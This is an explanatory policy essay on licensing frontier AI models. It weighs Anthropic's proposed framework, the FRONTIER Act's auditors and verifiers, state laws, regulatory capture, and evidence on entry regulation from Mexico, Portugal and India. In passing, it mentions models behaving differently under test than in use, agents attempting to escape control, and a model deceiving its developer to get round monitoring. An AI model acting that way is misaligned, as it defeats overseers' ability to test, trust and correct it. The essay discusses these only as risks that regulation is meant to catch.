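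The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay stops short of a licence, because developers would not have to wait for consent to release a model. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An independent evaluator would review their work. If a developer skipped these steps, or if the review found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could fine it, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The optional safeguards include a rule that the agency must go to court for any remedy and another that bars it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

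OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress in 2023 to require licences. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's later proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let the evaluator block a release.

Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Its annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to Kahn, and it was preparing to go public. It sells access to closed models, so a rule that burdened open-weight models more heavily would hurt its competitors. It already publishes safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, so a law requiring them would raise its costs less than those of a company starting from nothing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give its proposals substantial financial backing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would renew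 accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance, and in August David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of pursuing regulatory capture. But Anthropic's own models would be subject to the same rules, and a blocked release could cost it billions.

Other supporters have no models to sell. In a May 2026 letter, more than 60 groups allied with Trump backed giving the government a binding say over releases. In Congress, Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval, and the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would let officials block a release. Legislators can gain votes and influence from such bills, but the usual argument that firms support regulation to raise their rivals' costs does not apply to them.

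### Would a licence shut out competitors?

In an August post answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised Anthropic on a podcast, Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier developers and favour smaller ones. In an earlier statement on American AI policy, he praised California's SB 53 for exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A cluster of 100,000 high-end chips would pass the computing threshold in about three days, so most exemptions would come from the financial tests.

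Such thresholds would exempt universities and most start-ups. They would do less to help a newcomer that wanted to challenge Anthropic or Google, because it would probably be spending more than $1 billion a year before it had a competitive model. If training gets cheaper, a small firm could also build a dangerous model while exempt from the rules, and Anthropic accepts that a test based on capabilities may become necessary.

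Supporters also argue that the cost of computing already limits how many companies can train frontier models. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars, more than any start-up or academic group could afford, and compliance to cost a small fraction of that. If so, a licence would keep out few companies that would otherwise have entered. This argument is stronger against worries about paperwork than against worries about delay. Belfield would also let governments make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, which would give officials far more leverage over a developer than control of release dates would.

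Kahn compares AI licensing with restaurant regulation, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But restaurant inspectors work from a published list of requirements, and a closed kitchen can usually reopen once the owner fixes the fault. The comparison suggests that a predictable licence can coexist with competition, but it is less reassuring about a broad test of whether a model is "unacceptably dangerous".

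### Approval as a source of trust

A licence might enlarge the market. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, modelled a regulator that must approve products on the basis of experiments before anyone can sell them. Screening leaves fewer bad products on sale, which changes what buyers believe about the rest, so they may buy more.

Suppose 80 of 100 similar products are worth $100 each to a buyer and the other 20 do $200 of damage each. A buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay at most $40 for one. If a regulator rejects 15 of the bad ones and approves the rest, the average value of an approved product is about $82. An established company's customers may already trust it from experience, so a newcomer without a reputation could gain the most from a licence.

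The argument from trust applies only partly to frontier AI. A hospital might well pay more for an AI agent that officials had tested for attempts to escape control. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, because everyone shares the benefit. The argument is therefore strongest for harms to the customer, but the case for licensing rests mainly on harms to others.

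The 2010 model also assumes that experiments are unbiased and that firms cannot predict their results. AI developers can run similar tests before they apply, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Buyers could end up worse off if they trusted an approval more than it deserved.

Advance rules can also help newcomers by reducing their liability risk. When courts make mistakes, a firm cannot predict what it might owe, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that this risk discourages entry and innovation. Safety standards can reduce it if compliance protects the firm from some or all liability. A start-up that could not survive one bad verdict might welcome standards that offer this protection. Under Anthropic's framework, however, compliance would not in itself confer immunity or a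 safe harbour under state law.

### How much capture is too much

A licence could be worth its costs even if industry had some influence over the licensing agency. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, conclude from a set of case studies that capture is not universal and that existing safeguards already prevent some of it. In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter distinguish degrees of capture. It is weak when special interests make a regulation less useful but it still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation.

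For example, suppose a licence prevented $5 billion of expected harm a year and an honest agency imposed costs of $1 billion. If lobbying raised the costs to $3 billion, the licence would still leave the public $2 billion better off, and the capture would be weak. If lobbying raised them to $6 billion, the public would be $1 billion worse off, and the capture would be strong. On this view, evidence that companies would lobby a licensing agency is not enough to show that the country should do without one.

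Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture, but their suspicion is drawn from older industries and is only modest evidence of how an AI regulator would behave. A licence could also avoid strong capture and still be the wrong choice, for example if it did $2 billion of net good when audits by outside bodies could do $3 billion.

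## The case for outside verification, or for a licence with little discretion

Some people accept both that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and that officials with power over releases will attract lobbyists. They have proposed two compromises. In one, outside experts inspect developers and report what they find, but each developer still decides whether to release its models. The other requires a licence but binds officials to rules so specific that they have little room to grant favours.

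### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers, identified by characteristics such as how much they spend, instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

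They compare AI developers with banks. Officials can sensibly approve a drug because what its manufacturer does later seldom makes it more dangerous, but officials supervise banks because a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own controls fail. AI developers change their models constantly, and some of the dangers lie outside any model. For example, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm and build a powerful model of its own.

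Computing thresholds also miss some capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, its model that reasons at length before answering. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers could also dispute whether the count includes the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a run that crashed and had to restart, and a developer close to the threshold would prefer whichever answer kept it below. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities could be worse, because developers could escape it by not looking for those capabilities.

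Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their trigger could be used for a disclosure rule or a full licence. Licensing a company would take far fewer decisions than licensing each of its models, which would leave fewer occasions for lobbying. But each decision would matter more, since suspending a company's licence could stop all its models.

### The FRONTIER Act

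The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put outside verification into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company's size would determine how much scrutiny it faces.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every developer above the threshold to publish a report on each new model by the time of release, including the results of its risk assessments. Developers would also have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

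The next tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. Every year they would have to register with the department and hire an auditor to check that they had followed the framework. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

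The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that it contains about five companies. Each company would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, a harder job than the auditor's. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the auditor to a professor who checks that an essay is complete, and the verifier to one who assesses its argument.

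The measures are good enough only if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and worries about a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is one in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. Two honest verifiers could easily differ by that much, so the bill gives much of the discretion to verifiers instead of removing it.

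A company would not need its verifier's approval to release a model. It would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults. The verifier would then give the company an opinion on the plan, which the company would pass on to the department. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

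The Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days before making a full finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But the company could not go to court until the order was final, unless it had a constitutional claim. A company that earned $500 million a month from a model could lose about $750 million before a judge considered the case.

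The emergency power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would outlaw some informal delays, but not those that officials justified on other grounds.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two sponsors published in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft set its threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue and told CAISI to certify the verifiers. King notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The July bill gives the job to a new under secretary for AI security but provides no money for the office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* predicts that the office would be unprepared and underpowered.

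The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* says that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The text lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

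King's main objection is that a company enters the top tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before selling anything without needing a verifier. King wants Congress to close this gap. Someone worried about entrenchment might want to keep it, because it exempts the kind of newcomer most likely to challenge the incumbents.

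LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The state laws it would displace

Three states already have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual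 independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No annual audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
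| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Annual audit for large developers, and a licensed verifier for the largest |

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names three laws as the Act's targets. The bar has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Those in the top tier would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one. If the bar covers laws already in force, California's rules would lapse months before the federal ones replaced them. The Institute for Security and Technology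 warned of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal, which would also override state laws.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose its own verifier, and presumably pay it. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. King expects competition to keep standards high, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the department can revoke the licence of a verifier that does poor work. But developers may also want to avoid strict verifiers.

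Suppose a verifier earns $20 million from a developer and has an even chance of losing the account if it writes a harsh report. A harsh report then costs it $10 million on average. Suppose also that its licence is worth $100 million, and that the department would catch one in 20 unduly lenient reports and revoke the licence. An unduly lenient report then costs it $5 million on average. The verifier does better by being lenient unless the department catches more than one such report in ten.

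Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that before the 2008 financial crisis they took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities. Banks could also shop around for the agency that offered the best grade. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

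The bill contains some protection against this. The verifier must send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get a draft softened first. The department must write conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so its main worry would be losing its licence.

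One remedy comes from accounting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each account to rotate off after five years. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act also needs truly independent verification and company records made as events happen. The department could go further by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that does not yet exist.

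Any of these schemes would need experts who are independent of the developers, and there are few. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another, Ball, who also wrote about entity-based regulation, has joined OpenAI. Aviation regulators face a similar shortage and let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification.

Licensing verifiers would also create rents, because the law would force developers to buy a service that only licensed firms could sell. After 1975, American financial rules relied on the ratings of a few officially recognised agencies, and three firms came to dominate the business. Licensed AI verifiers might likewise lobby against new competitors and for more compulsory tests.

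The sums at stake in outside verification would probably be much smaller than those at stake in a licence to release a model. If five developers each paid verifiers $40 million a year and the verifiers kept a quarter of the fees as profit, the rent would be $50 million a year. A one-month delay to a model that earned $500 million a month could cost its developer ten times as much. Outside verification therefore gives companies less to lobby for, but it carries a greater risk that inspectors will be too lenient.

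### Making a licence harder to abuse

People who want a veto over releases can still use outside verification, as the MONITOR Act does. Five other features each address a particular failure:

- A deadline after which the developer may release the model stops officials from sitting on an application until the company offers them something.
- With published criteria, officials would find it hard to approve one company and refuse another with the same results.
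- Size thresholds spare small firms a cost that they could not spread over many customers.
- Judicial review allows a company to challenge a refusal that has no basis in the criteria.
- An expiry date forces Congress to vote again, so a licence that has come to protect incumbents does not last through inertia.

Each feature has a drawback. Developers can train a model to pass published tests without making it safer, and officials may need to keep tests involving weapons secret. Criteria also go out of date, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most expertise. The institute recommends that the agency consult the public and give reasons for each change. A size threshold can act as what the institute calls a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. Expiry dates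 bring lobbyists back at every renewal, as they do for temporary tax breaks.

The deadline has the most serious weakness, because an understaffed agency will miss it. If a full review takes w tester-days, an agency with N testers and T working days can complete N·T/w reviews before the deadline. An agency with 20 testers and 30 working days could complete two reviews of 300 tester-days each. If five developers applied in the same six weeks, it would have to let three models out untested or give each of the five only two-fifths of a full review.

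Developers could take advantage of a deadline by applying when the agency was busiest. They might also lobby for a smaller agency budget, which would be easier to defend in public than lobbying for approval of a dangerous model. Without a deadline, a staff shortage delays the companies' releases, which gives them an incentive to want a well-staffed agency. A deadline protects them from extortion but removes that incentive.

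Congress could reduce the problem by charging applicants enough to pay for reviewers, and by letting the agency extend the deadline once if it publishes a test result that justifies the delay. The FRONTIER Act charges large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

### Four disputed questions

The choice between a licence, a tightly limited licence and outside verification depends largely on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

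- Does requiring approval reduce the number of firms that enter a market, and would it do so in frontier AI, where computing already costs so much?
- Does official discretion turn into favouritism? If it rarely does, strict limits on officials may not be worth the loss of flexibility.
- Does rivalry between developers make AI safer? If rivals push one another to skimp on testing, a licence that left fewer of them might reduce the danger. If they compete to be trusted, it might increase it.
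- Does approval remove enough catastrophic risk to justify its costs? A licence that stopped few dangerous models would be a poor bargain even if nobody abused it.

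## What studies of entry rules across countries found

Most of the evidence on whether approval requirements keep firms out comes from studies of ordinary businesses such as shops and small factories, which in many countries need several permits before they can open. Economists have compared these requirements across countries and industries, and have studied what happened when governments reduced them.

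### Counting the paperwork in 85 countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues collected the rules for starting a company in 85 countries in 1999 for *The Regulation of Entry* (2002). To make the countries comparable, they considered the same hypothetical firm in each: a domestically owned limited company in the largest city, with 5 to 50 employees, rented premises and no foreign trade. They checked the published rules with government agencies and hired a law firm in each country to report on them.

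They counted a procedure each time the founder had to deal with someone outside the firm. In Bulgaria, for example, collecting the registration certificate and paying its fee at a bank counted as two. They measured time as the official number of business days and assumed that the founder knew every rule in advance and met no delays. The cost included fees and legal charges but not bribes, so the figures almost certainly understate the real burden.

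To start a business in the average country, a founder went through about ten procedures over 47 business days and paid fees equal to 47 per cent of a year's income per person. Canada required two procedures, which took two days and cost $280. The Dominican Republic required 21 and charged fees of more than four and a half times the average annual income per person. Madagascar's procedures took the longest, at 152 business days. Georgia's official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but a legal advisory firm could do it in three days for $610.

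The four economists used these counts to test two theories of why governments regulate entry. Under the public-interest theory, officials screen newcomers to protect the public from shoddy goods and pollution, so countries with more procedures should have better products and fewer harms. Public-choice theory predicts weaker competition in those countries if the procedures serve incumbents, as Stigler thought, and more corruption if they serve officials. The economists call the idea that officials benefit the "tollbooth" view, which corresponds to McChesney's rent extraction.

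Poor countries tend to have more procedures and worse outcomes, so the economists also compared countries while holding income per person constant. Countries with more procedures had fewer firms certified to international quality standards, and their water was no cleaner. Deaths from accidental poisoning were no lower, and deaths from intestinal infections were higher. Doubling the number of procedures was associated with an unofficial economy larger by about 4.5 per cent of GDP. This fits poorly with the public-interest theory, because unofficial firms escape nearly all the rules.

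Corruption had the strongest link to the number of entry procedures. On an index from 1 for the most corrupt countries to 10 for the cleanest, countries with twice as many procedures scored about 1.3 points lower than others at the same income. The link was stronger in the richer half of the sample, at about 1.3 points, than in the poorer half, at about 0.5, which suggests that it isn't found mainly where the state is weak.

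The evidence that incumbents benefited was weaker. Business people in heavily regulated countries reported less intense competition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the economists allowed for countries' income levels. They also did not find that listed companies in those countries earned higher returns, although they called their profit figures very crude. The study therefore supports the claim by critics of AI licensing about rent extraction more than their claim about entrenchment.

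Djankov and colleagues also found that, at the same income, countries with more representative and more constrained governments required fewer entry procedures, on five of the six political measures they tried. This is the opposite of what we should see if entry rules protect the public, because governments that answer to voters should then have more of them.

These are still correlations. The paper concedes that a country with many dishonest traders, poor courts and a timid press might sensibly screen new businesses more strictly and still end up with worse results than its neighbours. The findings held after controlling for the quality of the press and the courts, but no set of controls is complete. The direction of causation also matters for AI. If corrupt officials invent procedures so that they can charge for them, the correlation provides little evidence about what would happen when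 a fairly honest government added one procedure for safety reasons.

### Comparing industries within a country

Comparisons between countries can hardly separate the effect of paperwork from everything else that makes a country a bad place to do business. Klapper, Laeven and Rajan (2004), in *Entry Regulation as a Barrier to Entrepreneurship*, avoided much of this problem by comparing industries within each country. They reasoned that paperwork should matter most in industries that new firms naturally enter often, and hardly at all in a natural monopoly, where new firms would be rare anyway. They ranked industries by entry rates in the United States, where the official cost of starting a company was only 0.5 per cent of annual income per person.

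They had more than three million company records from 21 European countries for 1998 and 1999, and measured entry as the share of an industry's companies that were one or two years old. Leaving out the error term, their equation was

entry rate = industry effect + country effect + a × (industry's share of national sales) + b × (American entry rate × cost of entry in the country).

If high taxes in some country cut entry by three percentage points in every industry, the country effect absorbs the loss. The gap between retailing, which new firms enter often, and paper-making, which they seldom enter, stays the same. Only something that reduces entry more in retailing than in paper-making can affect b.

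The effect was clear but modest. The entry rate in retailing averaged five percentage points higher than in paper-making. That gap was half a point wider in the Czech Republic, where the fees were 8 per cent of income per person, than in Italy, where they were 20 per cent. The difference in fees thus changed the gap by about a tenth of its average size. The method cannot show how many firms Italy lost overall, because the country effect absorbs that as well.

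To check that the rules were the cause, Klapper and colleagues predicted each country's entry costs from the historical origin of its legal system, which nobody chose with today's start-ups in mind. The estimated effect barely changed. It was also much the same when they looked only at small industries, which have too little political influence to have written the rules. The effect was stronger in richer and less corrupt countries, probably because officials there enforce the rules.

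The rules seem to have harmed incumbents' performance too. In industries with high natural entry, value added per worker grew more slowly where entry was expensive. For example, the growth gap between retailing, a high-entry industry, and paper-making was 0.7 percentage points higher in the Czech Republic than in Italy, where entry was more expensive. Average growth was 1 per cent. The harm was mainly to firms more than five years old. This suggests that the paperwork was not weeding out bad firms, because if it had been, the firms that got through it should have done better than firms elsewhere. Italian companies were larger than British ones when young, but by the age of ten the British companies were about twice as big.

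The prediction about natural monopolies has some support. Fisman and Sarria-Allende, in *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization*, found that entry rules had little effect on the number or size of firms in industries with high natural barriers. In industries with low natural barriers, countries with heavy regulation had relatively few, large firms with relatively high operating margins. This is better evidence of entrenchment than the 85-country study could offer, but it comes from industries with low natural barriers. According to the summary in *Red Tape and Delayed Entry*, Fisman and Sarria-Allende also found that entry into industries with good growth prospects was slower where rules were costly.

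### What happened when governments cut the paperwork

Reforms give a cleaner test because researchers can compare the same place before and after. In 2002 Mexico began a programme that let small firms get an operating licence within two days, down from about 30 under the earlier municipal procedures. Municipalities joined at different dates, and only some industries qualified.

Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, used both features. Their preferred method compared new firms in eligible and ineligible industries in the same municipality, before and after the municipality joined. A local boom would lift both groups, so the comparison removes its effect. They used monthly social security records, which cover every formal employee in the country.

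Kaplan and colleagues found about 5 per cent more new firms a month in the eligible industries, with most of the increase in the first 15 months. Perhaps informal businesses and would-be founders had been waiting for easier rules, and the flow fell back once they had registered. The programme, which was meant for small firms, did not increase the number of new firms with more than ten employees. The Mexican government credited it with more than 75,000 new firms by July 2006, while Kaplan and colleagues estimated that around 4,000 would not have existed without it.

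They estimated that the programme's benefits, at 35.4 million pesos, still exceeded its costs of 5.9 million. But when a government survey asked owners of small firms about their main obstacle, only 1 per cent named the authorities, while almost half named competition or a lack of customers.

Bruhn (2011), in *License to Sell*, studied the same reform with other data and reported that it raised the number of registered businesses by 5 per cent. That is a much larger effect than a 5 per cent rise in new firms. In a town with 10,000 registered firms that gains 100 a month, 5 per cent more new firms would add 75 firms over 15 months, while 5 per cent more registered firms would add 500. Bruhn found that the new owners were mostly former wage earners, and that people who already ran unregistered businesses were no more likely to register them.

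Kaplan and colleagues think Bruhn's estimate is implausibly large. Carried forward to July 2006, it implies about 79,800 extra firms, more than the total that had registered through the programme. Bruhn's figures came from a household survey that treated a business as registered if it had a name. Some of the places that joined early also depended heavily on exports to the United States, which was in a slowdown, and local people who lost factory jobs may have opened small named stalls that the survey would count as registered. The social security records leave out firms with no registered employees, but allowing for those raises the estimate based on them only to about 6.8 per cent. The smaller estimate seems safer.

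Portugal also sharply cut the cost of starting a company. *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, by Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, studied the results using records that match employees to employers and describe the founders. The reform produced more firms and jobs, but mostly through marginal firms that the old rules would have deterred most easily. These were typically small firms in farming, construction or retailing, with less educated owners. In the working paper, Branstetter and colleagues added that these firms were less likely to survive their first two years than comparable firms started before the reform. VoxEU's *Prometheus unbound?*, a column on the Portuguese results, described the benefits as modest and warned economists against overselling such reforms.

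Portugal's old paperwork for new firms had kept out mainly weak ones, so the country lost less than a simple count of missing firms would suggest. But the paperwork kept them out by being tedious and expensive, without testing their quality, and a few strong founders may have given up as well.

### The World Bank's rankings

The World Bank based its annual *Doing Business* report on the method of Djankov and colleagues, and from 2003 it scored countries on how easily a firm could start and operate. Governments changed their laws to improve their rankings. The Bank sometimes overstated the effects of such reforms. According to Kaplan and colleagues, it credited programmes like Mexico's with raising firm creation by more than 20 per cent in several developing countries, based on before-and-after comparisons with no control group. In a review, COFEMER (2013), the Mexican agency behind the reform,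 noted the 2002 study's influence on *Doing Business* but considered natural experiments a more precise guide.

The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. WilmerHale, the law firm the Bank hired to investigate, concluded that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition and would have ranked 85th without the data changes.

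None of this affects the 1999 data used in the studies of 85 countries and of European industries, or the Mexican and Portuguese records, but it does weaken later research that relied on the affected rankings. It also suggests that published criteria may not protect an AI licence from lobbying. *Doing Business* had a public method and numerical scores, and the pressure was on the data used to produce them.

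### Has regulation slowed American start-ups?

New firms have made up a shrinking share of American businesses since the late 1970s, while the body of federal regulation has grown. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (2018), the economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok tested whether the growth in regulation explains the decline in new firms. They used a database that counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. If regulation were responsible, start-ups should have fallen most in the industries that gained the most rules. They found that federal regulation had little or no effect on the decline.

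In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tested whether new firms still enter the industries with the best profit opportunities. They measured opportunity with Tobin's q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A high q should attract new firms, because investors value existing firms at far more than it would cost to build similar ones. It did until the late 1990s, but after that entry stopped responding to q. They found that regulation and lobbying explained this, while changes in technology did not. Regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

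Both papers could be right. Regulation may have little to do with the general decline in start-ups, which has also hit lightly regulated industries, and still protect incumbents in the industries that lobby hardest. AI developers now lobby heavily, which makes the second finding more worrying for a licence. That finding is also harder to interpret, because firms may lobby more when they already dominate a market for other reasons. Neither paper isolates the effect of licensing, since a count of restrictive words gives a labelling rule the same weight as a rule that forbids a firm to sell anything without permission.

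### From shops to frontier developers

The studies of business registration leave out safety regulation almost entirely. The standard firm in the 85 countries was exempt from rules specific to its industry, including environmental ones. Of the ten or so procedures in the average country, fewer than one in 20 concerned health, safety or the environment. Klapper and colleagues dropped banking, utilities and health care from their sample. Mexico's government limited its fast track to industries that posed little risk to health or the environment, so hospitals and rubber manufacturers still had to use the slower process. The finding that countries with heavy paperwork don't have better products or cleaner water is therefore weak evidence against testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

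These studies are also a poor guide to how licensing would affect the number of frontier developers. The reforms in Mexico and Portugal brought in small shops and workshops, and Mexico's had no visible effect on new firms with more than ten employees. In frontier AI, the cost of computing is already a high natural barrier, and Fisman and Sarria-Allende found that entry rules made little difference in such industries. But their result on growing industries suggests that the rules could matter more for AI, since few industries are growing faster. Rules that applied to large investors or digital companies, such as India's industrial licences and Europe's privacy law, are closer comparisons.

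The findings would apply more directly to the thousands of small companies that adapt frontier models for particular uses. Most proposals exempt them through computing or revenue thresholds. If an agency required approval for each substantial modification, whoever made it, those companies would face something like the paperwork Portuguese shopkeepers faced before the reform, and many of the marginal ones would probably give up.

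The evidence on delay and corruption carries over better to AI licensing, because it depends less on the size of the firm and more on officials being able to hold something up. A Georgian founder could save 66 business days, or about three months, for $235, and a developer would pay far more to release a frontier model that much sooner. A licensing agency would probably have better-paid officials and closer scrutiny than a company registry in Tbilisi in 1999, and it would make far fewer decisions. But the index that Djankov and colleagues used mostly measures bribery. In return for a quick approval, an American official could ask for a change to the model's behaviour or a public show of support, and neither would appear in a corruption index.

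## What India's industrial licences did, 1951 to 1991

For about forty years, a company needed the central government's permission to open a large factory in most Indian industries. Officials decided each application separately. There is good evidence about the system because economists studied the licensing committee's files in the 1960s, and the government later freed industries from licensing in two stages, so researchers could compare industries freed early with those freed late.

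### Who needed a licence, and how committees decided

The Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951, as amended and published by India Code, covered factories in listed industries if they had at least 50 workers and used power, or at least 100 workers without it. An owner needed a licence to build a new plant, expand one substantially, move one or make a new article. "New article" was defined broadly, so a firm that made one listed product needed a licence to make another, or even to manufacture under a trade mark it had not used before. The licence could also set the plant's location and minimum size.

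The Act loosely defined a substantial expansion as one that substantially increased a plant's capacity or virtually amounted to a new undertaking. Officials took that to mean an increase of more than 10 per cent of licensed capacity, and in 1966 raised the figure to 25 per cent. In disputed cases the government's decision was final. In *Industrial Licensing* (1972), Parliament's Estimates Committee asked for the third time that the Act specify a percentage. Small firms were largely exempt. From 1964 most industries needed no licence for a new plant with fixed assets of up to 2.5 million rupees, about $525,000 at the time.

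India's officials decided whether to grant a licence mainly by asking whether the country needed more of the product, whereas a safety regulator asks whether the product is dangerous. The government's five-year plans set a capacity target for each industry, and a Licensing Committee judged applications against the targets. From 1962 the Ministry of Industry sorted products into three lists, which it revised every six months. Officials licensed products on the free list without consulting the committee, and the committee considered those on the merit list one by one. Officials normally refused applications for products on the rejection list because they judged that they had already licensed enough capacity.

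R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, reviewed the system for the Planning Commission in *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, with an interim report in 1966 and a final report in 1967. He found that the committee was supposed to serve six aims, including preventing monopoly, protecting small industry, spreading factories across the regions and helping new entrepreneurs. The Planning Commission never explained how to reconcile them, so an official could defend almost any decision by citing whichever aim supported it.

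The committee was also overloaded. It issued 998 licences under the first plan and 4,794, about 18 a week, under the second, according to Indian Liberals' *Industrial Licensing*, a summary of a 1969 booklet by the economist F. A. Mehta. A licence was only one of the first hurdles. A firm that needed foreign machinery, as most did, also had to get foreign exchange from a Capital Goods Committee. In January 1964, 251 licensed projects had been waiting more than a year for foreign exchange.

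### How a large group could fill the plan

Hazari looked most closely at the Birla family's group, the second largest in the country, with more than 300 companies. Between 1957 and June 1966 it made 938 applications, counting some that the committee considered more than once, and won 375 approvals. They covered almost every industrial product that India could make, apart from basic steel and electric power.

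Such a group could use its size to reserve part of the plan for itself. Licensing favoured whoever applied first and did not require a thorough feasibility study, so the group could apply early, through several companies, for the same product. The committee usually licensed 10 to 25 per cent more than the plan's target, mostly near the start of the plan. Once licences reached that amount, the product could go on the rejection list. Deferred applications kept their place ahead of new ones.

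Suppose the plan called for 100,000 tonnes of a chemical and the committee licensed 120,000. A group's four companies might win licences for 60,000 tonnes and build plants for only 20,000, while rivals built all of their 60,000. The country would be 20,000 tonnes short of its target, but officials would refuse a newcomer offering to supply the missing tonnes because they counted licensed capacity instead of built capacity. The group would benefit from the higher price the shortage caused, and it could still build its other plants if demand grew.

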